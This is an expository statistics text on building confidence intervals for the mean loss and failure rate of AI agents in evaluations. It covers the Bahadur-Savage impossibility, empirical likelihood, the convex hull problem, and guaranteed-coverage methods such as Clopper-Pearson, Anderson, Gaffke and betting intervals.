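*Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) defines an interval's coverage level over a class of distributions as its lowest coverage for any distribution in the class (strictly, the infimum). The paper states that this level is zero if the interval is bounded with certainty under even one distribution in the class, a result that applies to intervals people actually use. Under that one distribution, some number $m$ is so far out that the interval contains it less than 1% of the time. Adding a tiny probability of a sufficiently extreme value moves the mean to $m$ but leaves almost every sample unchanged, so the interval's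 coverage for the new distribution is at most about 1%. Choosing $m$ still farther out brings coverage as close to zero as one likes.

The proof uses losses as extreme as $200 billion on a single task because it establishes the full 95% for every $m$. Protection against such a loss may be unnecessary, but the more realistic agent with a $1.1 million accident in one task in 20,000 was enough to reduce coverage to 1%.

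### Escapes that do not work

Assuming thin tails is not enough to make the interval finite. According to Romano and Wolf, the theorem still holds if every distribution in the class has finite moments of all orders, which rules out the heavy-tailed distributions that usually cause trouble for averages. It even holds for the class of all distributions with a bounded range, if the bound can differ from one distribution to another. This class meets all three conditions, since a mixture of two bounded distributions is bounded. An evaluator therefore has to know a specific number that losses cannot exceed, not just that such a number exists.

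The evaluator also cannot estimate that number from the sample. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, goes through the corollaries of the 1956 paper. One corollary concerns quantities that are "uncontrollable" from above, for which no upper limit computed from the data has any positive coverage level. The variance and the largest possible outcome are examples. Under the usual measures of error, the expected error of any estimate of the mean is also uncontrollable, so giving a point estimate without an interval does not avoid the problem.

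The theorem still holds if the evaluator looks at each loss before deciding whether to test another task, as long as testing is certain to stop eventually. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) finds the same problem for a quantity other than a mean: the size of a jump at a threshold, which economists use to estimate the effects of policies with a cut-off.

Owen's argument and the theorem of Bahadur and Savage use the same mixture, but they call for different remedies. Owen's conclusion holds for each dataset and doesn't involve repeated sampling. With this ratio, this cut-off and no limit on the support, every mean passes the cut-off. Changing the method can fix this, for example by restricting the support to the sample. The theorem applies to every rule that turns data into a set of means, whether or not the rule uses likelihood. The only ways around it are to assume a smaller class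 of distributions or to accept a weaker guarantee than coverage at every sample size.

### Which quantities are affected

Both arguments rely on a probability that is small enough to go unnoticed in a sample but has a large effect on the quantity of interest. Many quantities are not this sensitive to small probabilities.

**The median.** Moving 0.96% of the probability to a far value shifts the median of 200 losses by about one place in the ranking, however far away the value is. With $k$ of the $n$ observed losses below a candidate median, the best distribution gives half its probability to those $k$ losses and half to the others. The ratio is

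$$R = \left(\frac{n}{2k}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{n}{2(n-k)}\right)^{n-k},$$

and it depends on the candidate only through $k$, so it is constant between neighbouring observations, as a plot in Owen's 2005 slides also shows. Probability on unobserved values would only lower it. For 200 distinct losses, the 95% interval runs from the 87th smallest to the 114th smallest. A median above all 200 losses would need half the probability on values that never occurred, at a ratio of $0.5^{200}$.

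The theorem also does not apply to medians. For any continuous distribution, the number of observations below the true median is binomial with probability one half, so this interval has 94.4% coverage for all of them. Widening it by one place at each end raises the coverage to 96%. *Nonparametric theory scale and location parameters* shows more generally that confidence bounds for a percentile of a continuous distribution are based on ranked observations.

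But the median is a poor measure of rare failures. An agent that causes a loss in 3% of tasks and one that causes a loss in 40% both have a median loss of zero. A high percentile would be more informative, but with 200 tasks the interval for the 99.5th percentile has no upper limit, because a candidate distribution can put 0.5% of its probability beyond any chosen value and still have a likelihood ratio of 0.37.

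For a failure rate, each outcome is 0 or 1, so the farthest possible value is 1. Putting probability $\varepsilon$ on that value raises the failure rate by at most $\varepsilon$, which is 0.96 percentage points for 200 tasks. The same holds for severity graded from 0 to 1. The theorem does not apply in either case because its second condition fails. No distribution on this range has a mean of 2, for example. The exact binomial interval is finite and has guaranteed coverage for 0-or-1 outcomes, and such intervals also exist for graded outcomes with a known range.

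If losses cannot be negative, the problem affects only the upper limit. The half of the proof that concerns larger means requires only that losses have no ceiling, so an interval with guaranteed coverage still has no useful upper limit. A lower limit is possible because unseen losses can only add to the mean. If 6 of 200 tasks cost at least $1,000 each, the exact binomial interval puts the probability of such a loss at no less than 1.1%, so the mean loss is at least $11. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests for means that assume only that outcomes are non-negative and allow infinite variance. An evaluator can therefore show with guaranteed confidence that an agent's mean loss is too high, but not that it is acceptably low, which is what a safety claim usually requires.

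**Importance-weighted failure rates.** Evaluators sometimes test an agent on one mix of tasks but want its failure rate on the mix it will see in deployment. They multiply each outcome by an importance weight, the frequency of that type of task in deployment divided by its frequency in the test. Owen uses similar weights for biased sampling, where an outcome that enters the sample with probability $u$ gets a weight proportional to $1/u$. With such weights, a failure counts as its weight instead of 1, so the outcomes have no upper bound unless the weights are limited.

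Suppose that one type of request makes up 10% of deployment but only one in 10,000 test tasks, so its weight is 1,000. A sample of 200 test tasks has a 98% chance of containing no such requests. If the agent always fails on them, its failure rate in deployment is at least 10%, but most samples would give no evidence of this. In the contamination argument, an unseen failure with a weight above about 105 pushes the weighted rate past 100%. Since a failure rate cannot exceed 100%, the upper end of the interval becomes 100%, which gives no useful upper bound.

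The evaluator can partly remedy this by using the constraint that correct weights average exactly 1 over the test distribution. In the example, the weights in a sample without the missing type would average about 0.9, a sign that the sample does not cover all of deployment. The averages of the weighted failures and weighted successes must sum to 1, so a lower limit for the successes gives an upper limit for the failures.

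**A category missing from the sample.** An overall failure rate may have a narrow interval while the rate in one category has no useful interval. If a sample contains no Welsh tasks, a candidate distribution can give them any failure rate between 0 and 1 without affecting the likelihood of the observed outcomes, so the interval for Welsh tasks is the whole known range. Angelopoulos and colleagues define their guaranteed interval for categories this way, giving a category with observations an interval around its own average and a category with none the full range. If Welsh tasks make up 1% of all tasks, they can change the overall rate by at most one percentage point, but someone who uses the agent in Welsh still has no useful bound on its failure rate in that language.

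The difficulty is even greater for failure rates on individual prompts if prompts almost never repeat. Each new prompt is then effectively a category that the sample missed. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that intervals with guaranteed coverage for these rates cannot shrink to zero width as the sample grows, even though outcomes lie between 0 and 1. If the agent's failure probability on every prompt is between 10% and 90%, their bound implies that 95% intervals are at least 17 percentage points wide on average, for any number of tasks.

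### Why the sample-only interval does not contradict the theorem

When the support is restricted to the sample, the interval for a mean always lies between the smallest and largest observations. Because it is always bounded, the theorem implies that its coverage level over all distributions with a finite mean is zero. Yet its coverage approaches 95% for each distribution that meets the conditions of Owen's theorem. These results are compatible because the coverage level is the worst case over all distributions at a given sample size, while Owen's theorem describes the limit for a fixed distribution as the sample grows.

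Consider three agents that cause either no loss or one kind of accident. All have a true mean loss of $1,000 per task. If a sample contains no accident, the sample-only interval is the single point 0 and misses the true mean. Coverage therefore cannot exceed the probability that the sample contains at least one accident:

| Accident | 200 tasks | 20,000 tasks | 2 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
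| 1 in 1,000 tasks, costing $1 million | 18% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 tasks, costing $100 million | 0.2% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million tasks, costing $10 billion | 0.002% | 0.2% | 18% |

As with the normal interval for rare failures, some sample size is large enough for each agent (pointwise validity), but no single size is large enough for all such agents (which uniform validity would require). An evaluator who does not know which row the agent is in therefore cannot tell from Owen's theorem whether 20,000 tasks are enough.

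Standard tests have the same weakness, even when outcomes lie in a narrow range. *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example using the $t$-test of a zero mean against a positive one. An outcome equals a small positive number $p$ with probability $1-p$, and $-(1-p)$ with probability $p$, so the true mean is exactly zero. If $p$ is about 1 in 1,900, then 90% of samples of 200 contain only the positive value. Their standard deviation is zero, so the test rejects the true hypothesis with apparent certainty. A smaller $p$ gives the same 90% for samples of 10 billion. All outcomes lie between -1 and 1, but the $t$-test does not use this range, so knowing it does not prevent the error.

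More refined approximations do not solve this problem. Romano and Wolf point out that bootstrap intervals also have a coverage level of zero, as do methods whose coverage error shrinks faster than that of the normal interval. The faster rate holds for each distribution separately, so it does not give a single sample size that works for all distributions either. The same is true of the Bartlett-corrected empirical likelihood interval.

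Romano and Wolf observed this shortfall in simulations, drawing 1,000 samples from a distribution that gives 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. With 10 observations, the normal interval and three kinds of bootstrap interval, all with a stated coverage of 95%, contained the true mean only 35% of the time. With 30 observations, the normal interval contained it 76% of the time and the Studentized bootstrap interval only 42%. For a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, the normal interval with 30 observations contained the mean 94% of the time. A method's good coverage on smooth, symmetric data is therefore weak evidence that it will work for rare failures.

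Uniform guarantees are possible for unbounded losses if the evaluator can limit the distributions in some other way. *Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs intervals with guaranteed coverage for unbounded outcomes by restricting their moments. The simplest restriction is a known limit on the standard deviation. With a limit of $1,000, Chebyshev's inequality puts the mean of 200 losses within $316 of the true mean in at least 95% of samples. The theorem does not apply here because this class of distributions is not closed under mixing. A mixture of two distributions with distant means can have a much larger standard deviation than either.

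But an agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million accident has a standard deviation of about $31,600. Assuming that the standard deviation is at most $1,000 rules out this accident. The sample cannot confirm that assumption, because the variance is one of the uncontrollable quantities. The limit has to come from outside the data, for example from a contract that caps the loss on each task.

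## Restricting the support to the sample, or using a known range

A cap on the loss from each task also makes the empirical likelihood interval finite. If no task can cost more than $10,000, the 0.96% of probability that a candidate distribution may put on unseen losses adds at most $96 to the mean. Owen called it the natural restriction to let candidate distributions use any value between $-M$ and $M$, for some finite $M$. He nevertheless built his method on sample-only support because a statistician might not be willing to name a bound, and because searching over $n$ weights is a finite problem, unlike searching over all distributions on a range.

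The second reason is weak, because a known range requires only one more weight than the sample does. The first is a good reason when losses are in dollars and nobody knows how large they can get. But Owen notes that the interval stays the same if candidate distributions may use every value between the smallest and the largest observation, so sample-only support still assumes a bound, namely the worst outcome in the sample. If the largest of 200 losses was $40, the interval is the one you would get by assuming that the agent can never lose more than $40 on a task.

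Some restriction is necessary for an unbounded mean, and restricting the support to the sample requires no outside knowledge. A failure rate does not need this restriction because its known range already keeps the interval finite. Owen notes in his lectures that if we knew a set containing all possible outcomes, we could use it.

### When the two supports agree

Owen also argued that the choice makes little difference in large samples. The probability outside the sample is at most about $1.92/n$, so for outcomes between 0 and 1 it moves the upper end of the interval by at most the same amount. The distance from the sample mean to the upper end is itself about $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. The ratio of the two is

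$$\frac{1.92/n}{1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{0.98}{\sigma\sqrt{n}},$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

When failures are rare, however, $\sigma^2$ is close to the failure rate $p$, so $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ is about $\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of failures. Whether a sample is large enough therefore depends on the number of failures, not the number of tasks. If an agent fails once in 20,000 tasks, a sample of 20,000 contains one failure on average, and the possible shift is still about as large as the normal interval's margin.

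When outcomes are only 0 or 1, the two supports give the same interval unless every task succeeded or every task failed. For 6 failures in 200 tasks, for example, both give 1.2% to 6.0%.

### No failures in 200 tasks

If the agent completes all 200 tasks without a failure, restricting the support to the sample gives an interval from 0 to 0 at any confidence level.

The betting interpretation shows what goes wrong. A gambler who bets against a positive failure rate wins on every success and loses on a failure. If only observed outcomes count, no outcome in this sample can make the gambler lose, so the stakes can be as high as one likes. The winnings then have no limit, and the data appear to refute every positive rate completely. Under the known range, the gambler must be able to pay for a failure even though none occurred. For a claimed rate $p$, the largest affordable bet multiplies the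 money by $1/(1-p)$ on each success, and the likelihood ratio is

$$R(p) = (1-p)^{200}.$$

This stays above the cut-off of 0.147 up to

$$p = 1 - e^{-1.92/200} \approx 0.96\%.$$

An interval from 0 to 0.96% is much better than 0 to 0, but it is still too short. If the true rate is just above 0.96%, the agent completes all 200 tasks without a failure 14.7% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. In another 1.3% of samples, the agent fails six or more tasks and the whole interval lies above the true rate. Coverage at this rate is therefore only about 84%, because the cut-off is meant for an approximately normal sample mean and a count that averages about two failures is far from normal.

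More tasks do not remove this dip. They only move it to a lower rate, because the upper limit after a clean sample always lies where such a sample has a probability of 14.7%. (The exact binomial interval extends to 1.8% for the same data.)

The following table compares coverage for 200 tasks.

| True failure rate | Samples without a failure | Coverage, sample-only support | Coverage, known range |
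|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81.9% | 16.4% | 98.3% |
| 0.5% | 36.7% | 61.4% | 98.1% |
| 1% | 13.4% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 3% | 0.2% | 96.5% | 96.5% |

The known range helps only at failure rates below 0.96%, where it makes a large difference. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% would complete 200 tasks without a failure 13% of the time, so an evaluator who sees no failures in 200 tasks should be cautious about reporting a rate below 1%.

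Bootstrap intervals have the same defect as sample-only support. Romano and Wolf show this with an outcome that equals 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At a rate of 0.05%, 90% of samples of 200 contain only zeros. Every resample from such a sample is also all zeros, so the bootstrap interval is the single point 0, however many resamples the evaluator draws. Coverage at this rate is at most about 10%, and it approaches zero as $p$ shrinks. The coverage level of the bootstrap is therefore zero even for outcomes between 0 and 1.

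An upper limit of zero causes trouble in programs that repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards. Cappé, Garivier and colleagues (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation*, study a rule that always picks the option with the highest upper limit. If an option's first few rewards were all 0, restricting the support to the sample would give it an upper limit of 0, and the rule would never pick it again while any other option had a positive limit. They fix this by adding the largest possible reward to the support, an idea they credit to Honda and Takemura.

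With this addition, Cappé and colleagues could also prove a guarantee for every sample size. For i.i.d. outcomes between 0 and 1, suppose the interval keeps all means with $-\log R \le t$. The probability that its upper end fails to exceed the true mean is then at most

$$e\,(n+2)\,e^{-t}.$$

For 200 tasks and the usual $t = 1.92$, this bound is about 80, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 2.5% requires a $t$ of about 10, which raises the upper limit after 200 tasks without a failure from 0.96% to 4.9%. Cappé and colleagues doubt that the factor $n+2$ is necessary, so the interval is probably much wider than the guarantee requires.

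The usual cut-off can still do well on average. Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2019), in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, used logs from one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform, with known ranges for both the rewards and the importance weights. They computed 2,400 intervals with a stated coverage of 95% from 40 datasets. The empirical likelihood intervals contained the true value 97.5% of the time, while normal intervals of about the same width contained it 91.2% of the time. Binomial intervals reached 99.6% but were nearly three times as wide. The method also used the fact that the weights average 1, a constraint that can force probability outside the sample, so the known ranges don't account for all of this success. A dip in coverage like the one near 1% could easily go unnoticed in an average over 40 datasets.

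### Samples with only mild failures

With graded severity, the supports can differ even when the sample contains failures. Suppose 199 of the 200 tasks have severity 0 and one has severity 0.1, so the sample mean is 0.0005. Under sample-only support, the mean can rise only if the one mild failure gets more weight. At the cut-off, that failure has 4.4 times its original weight, and the upper limit for the mean severity is 0.0022.

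Under the known range, a candidate distribution may also put some probability on unobserved severities. As with unseen losses, the likelihood does not depend on which value receives this probability, so the mean is highest when all of it is at 1 and lowest when all of it is at 0. Karampatziakis and colleagues prove a similar result for their problem, where the extra probability always sits at a single extreme point. The search therefore needs only $n+1$ weights.

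The upper limit even has a simple formula. The gambler's largest affordable bet against a mean of $\mu$ loses everything on an outcome of 1, and multiplies the money by $(1-X_i)/(1-\mu)$ on an outcome $X_i$. The likelihood ratio is one divided by the final amount,

$$R(\mu) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1-\mu}{1-X_i},$$

and setting it equal to 0.147 gives the upper limit

$$U = 1 - e^{-1.92/n}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-X_i)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

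With one mild failure, the product is 0.9 and $U$ is 0.0101, more than four times the sample-only limit. The candidate distribution at $U$ assigns a probability of 0.95% to a severity of 1 and raises the weight of the mild failure by only a tenth.

The formula holds as long as the best candidate puts some probability on an unobserved severity of 1. Otherwise the two supports give the same upper limit. Here are the limits for several samples of 200 tasks, where all unlisted outcomes are 0.

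| Failures in the sample | Sample mean | Upper limit, sample-only support | Upper limit, known range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.0096 |
| One of severity 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0022 | 0.0101 |
| Ten of severity 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0086 | 0.0148 |
| One of severity 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0109 | 0.0130 |
| One of severity 0.9 | 0.0045 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |

The gap is still large with ten mild failures, but a single failure of severity 0.9 eliminates it. Putting extra weight on that failure raises the mean almost as much as putting probability at 1, and it also raises the likelihood of the sample. Any single failure with a severity of at least 0.78 has the same effect, so the upper limit in the earlier example with two serious and four partial failures stays at 0.042.

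So the choice of support matters most for an agent that looks safe. Suppose an agent causes a failure of severity 1 in 0.9% of tasks and very few mild ones. Its mean severity is at least 0.009, but 16% of samples of 200 tasks contain no serious failure. If such a sample contains one mild failure, restricting the support to the sample gives a limit of 0.0022, less than a quarter of the true mean.

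The known-range limit allows for serious failures even though none were observed, but 200 tasks without a serious failure are only weak evidence that the rate of such failures is below 0.9%. The range can be shortened if the nature of the tasks limits how severe a failure can be. If severity cannot exceed 0.3, for example, the upper limit for the sample with one mild failure falls from 0.0101 to 0.0035. Taking the range from the observed severities instead would amount to restricting the support to the sample again.

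### Remedies for the convex hull problem

Restricting the support to the sample causes what statisticians call the convex hull problem. For a single mean, the convex hull is the range from the smallest to the largest observation. Any mean outside this range has an infinite $-2\log R$, so the confidence interval excludes it at any finite cut-off.

The problem also affects continuous outcomes. Kostyrka (2025), in *Extrapolated empirical likelihood as a solution to the convex-hull-violation problem*, gives the probability that all $n$ observations fall on the same side of the true mean as $q^n + (1-q)^n$, where $q$ is the probability that one outcome is below the mean. For five observations from a normal distribution, this is about 6%. For a log-normal distribution whose rare large values pull the mean above 69% of the outcomes, it is about 16%.

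The problem is worse when several means are estimated at once. Emerson and Owen (2009), in *Calibration of the empirical likelihood method for a vector mean*, simulated samples of ten observations of four normal variables. A formula they cite gives a 25% chance that the true means lie outside the convex hull of such a sample. A test with a stated error rate of 5% rejected the true means about 47% of the time, so the hull accounts for only part of the error.

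Chen, Variyath and Abraham proposed a remedy in 2008 that does not require a known range. For each candidate mean $\mu$, they add an artificial observation on the far side of $\mu$ from the sample mean,

$$X_{n+1} = \mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(n)\,(\bar X - \mu),$$

and compute the likelihood ratio for all $n+1$ observations. The candidate now always lies inside the hull, and the chi-squared limit still holds.

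Adding an artificial observation does not help after 200 tasks with no failures. To test a mean failure rate of $\mu$, the method places the artificial observation at $3.65\,\mu$, so a candidate distribution has to give it 27% of the probability to reach that mean. This makes $-2\log R$ equal to 118 for every positive $\mu$, and the interval is still 0 to 0. The artificial observation can also have an impossible value. For example, to test a failure rate of 1% when the observed rate is 3%, the method adds a task with $-0.043$ failures.

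In very small samples, the remedy can make the interval infinitely long. Emerson and Owen found that the adjusted $-2\log R$ has an upper bound that depends only on $n$. With four observations of a single variable, the bound is 3.2, which is below the cut-off of 3.84, so the 95% interval is the whole real line whatever the data. Their own version adds two points that together leave the sample mean unchanged, with one a fixed number of standard deviations from the candidate mean. This removes the upper bound, but it requires a nonzero standard deviation, which a sample without failures does not have.

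Kostyrka replaces only the extreme part of the likelihood ratio. The method keeps $-2\log R$ unchanged from the sample mean outward until it reaches a high value, about 8.8 for 200 observations. Beyond that point, one version continues the curve as a parabola that matches its value, slope and curvature there. Another version changes smoothly from the curve to the squared distance from the sample mean, measured in standard errors. Both versions are finite everywhere. The junction moves outward as $n$ grows, so the large-sample theory still applies.

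With the chi-squared cut-off, this hardly changes the 95% interval, because the replaced part of the curve usually lies outside the interval. The replacement helps when an evaluator estimates the cut-off by resampling, where infinite values are a nuisance. Kostyrka compared the methods on 10,000 simulated samples per setting, placing the artificial points at distances recommended by Liu and Chen. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for several populations and sample sizes.

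| Method | Normal, n = 5 | Chi-squared, n = 10 | Log-normal, n = 5 | Log-normal, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-only | 80.9% | 83.6% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| Extrapolated (parabola) | 81.1% | 83.6% | 70.3% | 87.0% |
| One-point adjustment | 84.2% | 89.5% | 75.9% | 90.1% |
| Balanced adjustment | 95.4% | 87.8% | 83.1% | 88.7% |
| Sample-only, resampled cut-off | 84.5% | 89.1% | 72.8% | 90.8% |
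| Extrapolated, resampled cut-off | 97.7% | 91.1% | 91.6% | 90.9% |

For the sample-only method with a resampled cut-off, Kostyrka replaced every resample whose hull did not contain the original mean. This discards the most extreme resamples and makes the cut-off too low. Extrapolation keeps most of them, which raises coverage from 72.8% to 91.6% for five log-normal observations. With 20 observations, such resamples are rare and extrapolation has no advantage. Coverage is then about four points below 95% for both methods.

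None of these populations resembles an evaluation in which nearly every outcome is 0. Extrapolation does not help with any resample of 0/1 outcomes, because it requires at least two distinct values. A resample without failures has only one, so Kostyrka's procedure redraws it.

With a known range, resamples without failures can be used without any extrapolation. In the earlier example of 2 failures in 200 tasks, these resamples made the cut-off infinite under sample-only support. Redrawing them gives a cut-off of 3.21, below the chi-squared value of 3.84, and puts the upper end of the interval at 2.8%. If candidate distributions may instead put probability on the value 1, a resample without failures has $-2\log R = -400\log(0.99) = 4.02$ at the original sample mean of 0.01. The cut-off is then also 4.02, and the upper end is 3.1%.

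## Intervals whose coverage is guaranteed at every sample size

Cut-offs from the chi-squared distribution and from resampling are both approximate, so the coverage of the intervals can fall below 95% at some failure rates. When outcomes have a known range, the theorem of Bahadur and Savage does not apply, and an evaluator can use intervals with guaranteed coverage. These intervals are wider, by an amount that varies greatly between methods.

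### How many failure-free tasks are enough?

A safety claim usually concerns only the upper end of the interval, as in "the failure rate is below 1%". For such a claim an evaluator can use a one-sided limit, which allows the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. After $n$ tasks without a failure, the exact binomial limit is the rate at which a failure-free sample has a probability of 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

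If none of 200 tasks fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.49%. The upper end of the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is higher, at 1.83%, because that interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 gives a limit for any i.i.d. outcomes between 0 and 1, graded or not. The probability that the sample mean falls short of the true mean $\mu$ by $t$ or more is at most

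$$P(\bar X \le \mu - t) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right side to 5% gives the upper limit $\bar X + \sqrt{\log(20)/(2n)}$, which is about 8.7% after 200 tasks without a failure. This is far higher than it needs to be, since an agent with a failure rate of 8.7% would get through 200 tasks without a failure only about once in 70 million attempts. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) explain in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* that the limit is loose because the inequality allows for a variance of 1/4, the largest possible on this range. A failure indicator has that variance only if the agent fails half the time.

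The exact formula also gives the number of tasks an evaluator needs. To put the limit at or below a rate $p$, a sample without failures must contain at least

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

tasks. A limit of 0.1% therefore requires 2,995 tasks, and a limit of 0.001% requires about 300,000. With Hoeffding's inequality the numbers would be about 1.5 million and 15 billion.

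These numbers assume that no failure occurs. Even an agent with a true rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tasks. With one failure, it takes about 4,740 tasks for the exact limit to fall to 0.1%.

The exact binomial guarantee holds only for a number of tasks fixed in advance. If an evaluator sees one failure in 2,995 tasks, then runs another 1,747 and applies the one-failure limit, the agent gets a second chance to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the first test 5.0% of the time. In another 2.6% of cases, it fails exactly once in the first 2,995 tasks and never in the extension, so its total chance of wrongly passing is 7.6%.

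### From a band for the distribution to an interval for the mean

Graded outcomes have no exact formula as simple as the binomial one. Anderson proposed a method in 1967 that starts from the distribution function $F(x)$, the probability that an outcome is at most $x$. The sample version of this function is the share of observed outcomes that are at most $x$. For any distribution, the probability is at least 95% that the two functions differ by no more than about $1.36/\sqrt n$ at every $x$. This gives a band around the sample function that contains the whole true function with at least that probability. Anderson's interval consists of the means of all distributions inside the band, so it contains the true mean whenever the band contains the true function.

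In the earlier example of 200 tasks with two serious and four partial failures, the band extends 0.096 to each side. The distribution in the band with the highest mean moves a probability of 0.096 from the lowest outcomes, which are all 0, to a severity of 1. This raises the mean from 0.02 to 0.116. The two-sided Hoeffding interval has the same upper end, so Anderson's method doesn't give a tighter upper bound when nearly all outcomes are 0.

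Romano and Wolf found that for outcomes spread uniformly between 0 and 1, Anderson's interval is about 2.4 times as wide as the normal interval in large samples. Since width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, Anderson's method needs about 5.76 times as many observations for the same precision. By the same calculation, for a failure rate of 3%, where the standard deviation is only 0.17, Anderson's interval is about four times as wide as the normal interval and needs more than 16 times as many observations.

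Romano and Wolf proved that no interval built from a confidence band for the whole distribution, whatever the band's shape, can match the normal width for every distribution. Such a band gives simultaneous limits for the mean outcome, the mean squared outcome and many other averages. If the limits for the first two were both as narrow as possible, each would miss in 5% of samples, and usually not in the same ones. The band would then fail in more than 5% of samples, which contradicts its guarantee.

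### The smallest attainable width

How narrow can a guaranteed interval be? Suppose an interval has coverage of at least 95% for every distribution on $[0,1]$ and every $n$. Romano and Wolf proved that if, under some distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, its half-width multiplied by $\sqrt n$ settles at or below a number $a$ as the sample grows, then

$$a \ge 1.96\,\sigma.$$

This is the half-width of the normal interval. An interval that attains this half-width must be centred on the sample mean, apart from differences that vanish faster than the width. A guaranteed interval can have a smaller half-width in some samples only if it has a larger one in others.

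The proof considers distributions very close to the true one. If the true density is $f(x)$ with mean $\mu_0$, a neighbour has the density

$$f(x)\left[1 + \frac{\theta\,(x-\mu_0)}{\sqrt n}\right],$$

which gives slightly more probability to high outcomes when $\theta$ is positive. Its mean is higher by $\theta\sigma^2/\sqrt n$. A sample of size $n$ cannot reliably distinguish such neighbours, yet the interval must have 95% coverage for all of them. In the limit, the problem becomes that of finding the mean of a normal distribution from a single observation, where 1.96 standard deviations on each side is the best one can do.

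Romano and Wolf also constructed an interval that attains this width. It uses a band like Anderson's, but only to rule out distributions far from the data. Their 95% version for small samples works as follows.

1. Draw a band that misses the true distribution with a probability of at most 0.5%.
2. For every distribution in the band, work out how far the sample mean can stray from the true mean, leaving a 2% chance of error on each side.
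3. Use the largest of these distances in each direction as the margins.

If the band contains the true distribution, the margins are at least as large as that distribution requires. The chances of error add up to at most 4.5%. As the sample grows, the band converges to the true distribution, and the largest distance approaches the correct distance.

Romano and Wolf concluded that the drawback of a guarantee is "negligible", but this applies to very large samples. Step 2 requires a search over infinitely many distributions. A cruder version that can be computed by hand keeps the guarantee, but they found it "much too wide" for a reasonable sample. Their simulations therefore used an approximation based on resampling, which gives up the strict guarantee. For 30 uniform outcomes, the approximate interval had an average width of 0.26, compared with 0.46 for Anderson's interval and 0.20 for the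 normal interval. For an agent that fails 5% of the time, the widths were 0.22, 0.32 and 0.11 respectively, although the normal interval's coverage was far below 95% in that case.

### Random weights on the sample

A practical interval with both properties became available in 2026. Norbert Gaffke proposed the underlying test in 2005 and conjectured that it was valid. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vlassis and Thomas have proved the conjecture.

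Like empirical likelihood, Gaffke's method reweights the sample, but it draws the weights at random. To find the upper end of a 95% interval for 200 outcomes between 0 and 1, it adds one artificial outcome of 1. It then cuts the line from 0 to 1 at 200 random points and computes a weighted mean, using the lengths of the 201 pieces as weights. The upper end is the 97.5th percentile of this mean over repeated random cuts. The lower end is the 2.5th percentile when the artificial outcome is 0 instead. If every outcome is either 0 or 1, the result is exactly the Clopper-Pearson interval. If all 200 outcomes are 0, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.49%, however many grades of severity the rubric has.

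Ming and colleagues proved that the width of the guaranteed interval approaches that of the normal interval in large samples. In their simulation with a failure rate of 10%, the average width was 0.127 for 100 tasks and 0.038 for 1,000. The normal formula with the true standard deviation gives 0.118 and 0.037, so the guaranteed interval is about 8% wider at 100 tasks and 3% wider at 1,000.

In small samples, Gaffke's interval is considerably narrower than those from older guaranteed methods. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared intervals for outcomes of 0, 0.5 and 1, averaging the width over 3,321 distributions. With 30 observations, the average width was 0.27 for Gaffke's interval, 0.43 for Anderson's and 0.47 for Hoeffding's. Abraham's Python and R packages, both called gaffke, compute the endpoints of Gaffke's interval in under a millisecond without simulating weights.

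Ming and colleagues constructed a valid interval that is never longer than Gaffke's and is slightly shorter for some samples. Each of Gaffke's limits depends on an ordering of possible samples from lower to higher. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) proves that no valid limit with the same ordering can be tighter.

### Betting with stakes fixed in advance

The gambler from the dual form of empirical likelihood provides another route to a guarantee. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, let a gambler start with one dollar and bet against the claim that the mean is $m$. After $n$ outcomes the gambler's capital is

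$$K_n(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_i\,(X_i-m)\big).$$

The gambler must choose each stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing $X_i$, but may base it on all the earlier outcomes. Stakes must lie between $-1/(1-m)$ and $1/m$ so that the capital cannot become negative. The 95% interval contains every $m$ for which the capital is below 20 dollars.

Empirical likelihood uses the same product with a single $\lambda$, chosen after all the data are in to make the product as large as possible. Its chi-squared cut-off of 0.147 excludes a mean once betting with this $\lambda$ would have turned one dollar into $1/0.147$, or 6.8 dollars. This threshold is lower than the one for the gambler, who bets without hindsight.

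The threshold of 6.8 is lower than 20 because it relies on the sample mean being approximately normal at one fixed sample size. Under that assumption, the hindsight capital against the true mean would exceed 20 in only about 1.4% of large samples. The threshold of 20 has to work for every distribution on the range and every rule for choosing stakes, and under some rules the capital reaches 20 with the full 5% probability allowed. For example, a gambler who stakes everything on each task succeeding, against a failure rate $p$, has $(1-p)^{-n}$ dollars after $n$ successes and nothing after a failure. If the true rate is $p$ and $(1-p)^n$ equals 5%, the capital is 20 dollars with a probability of exactly 5%.

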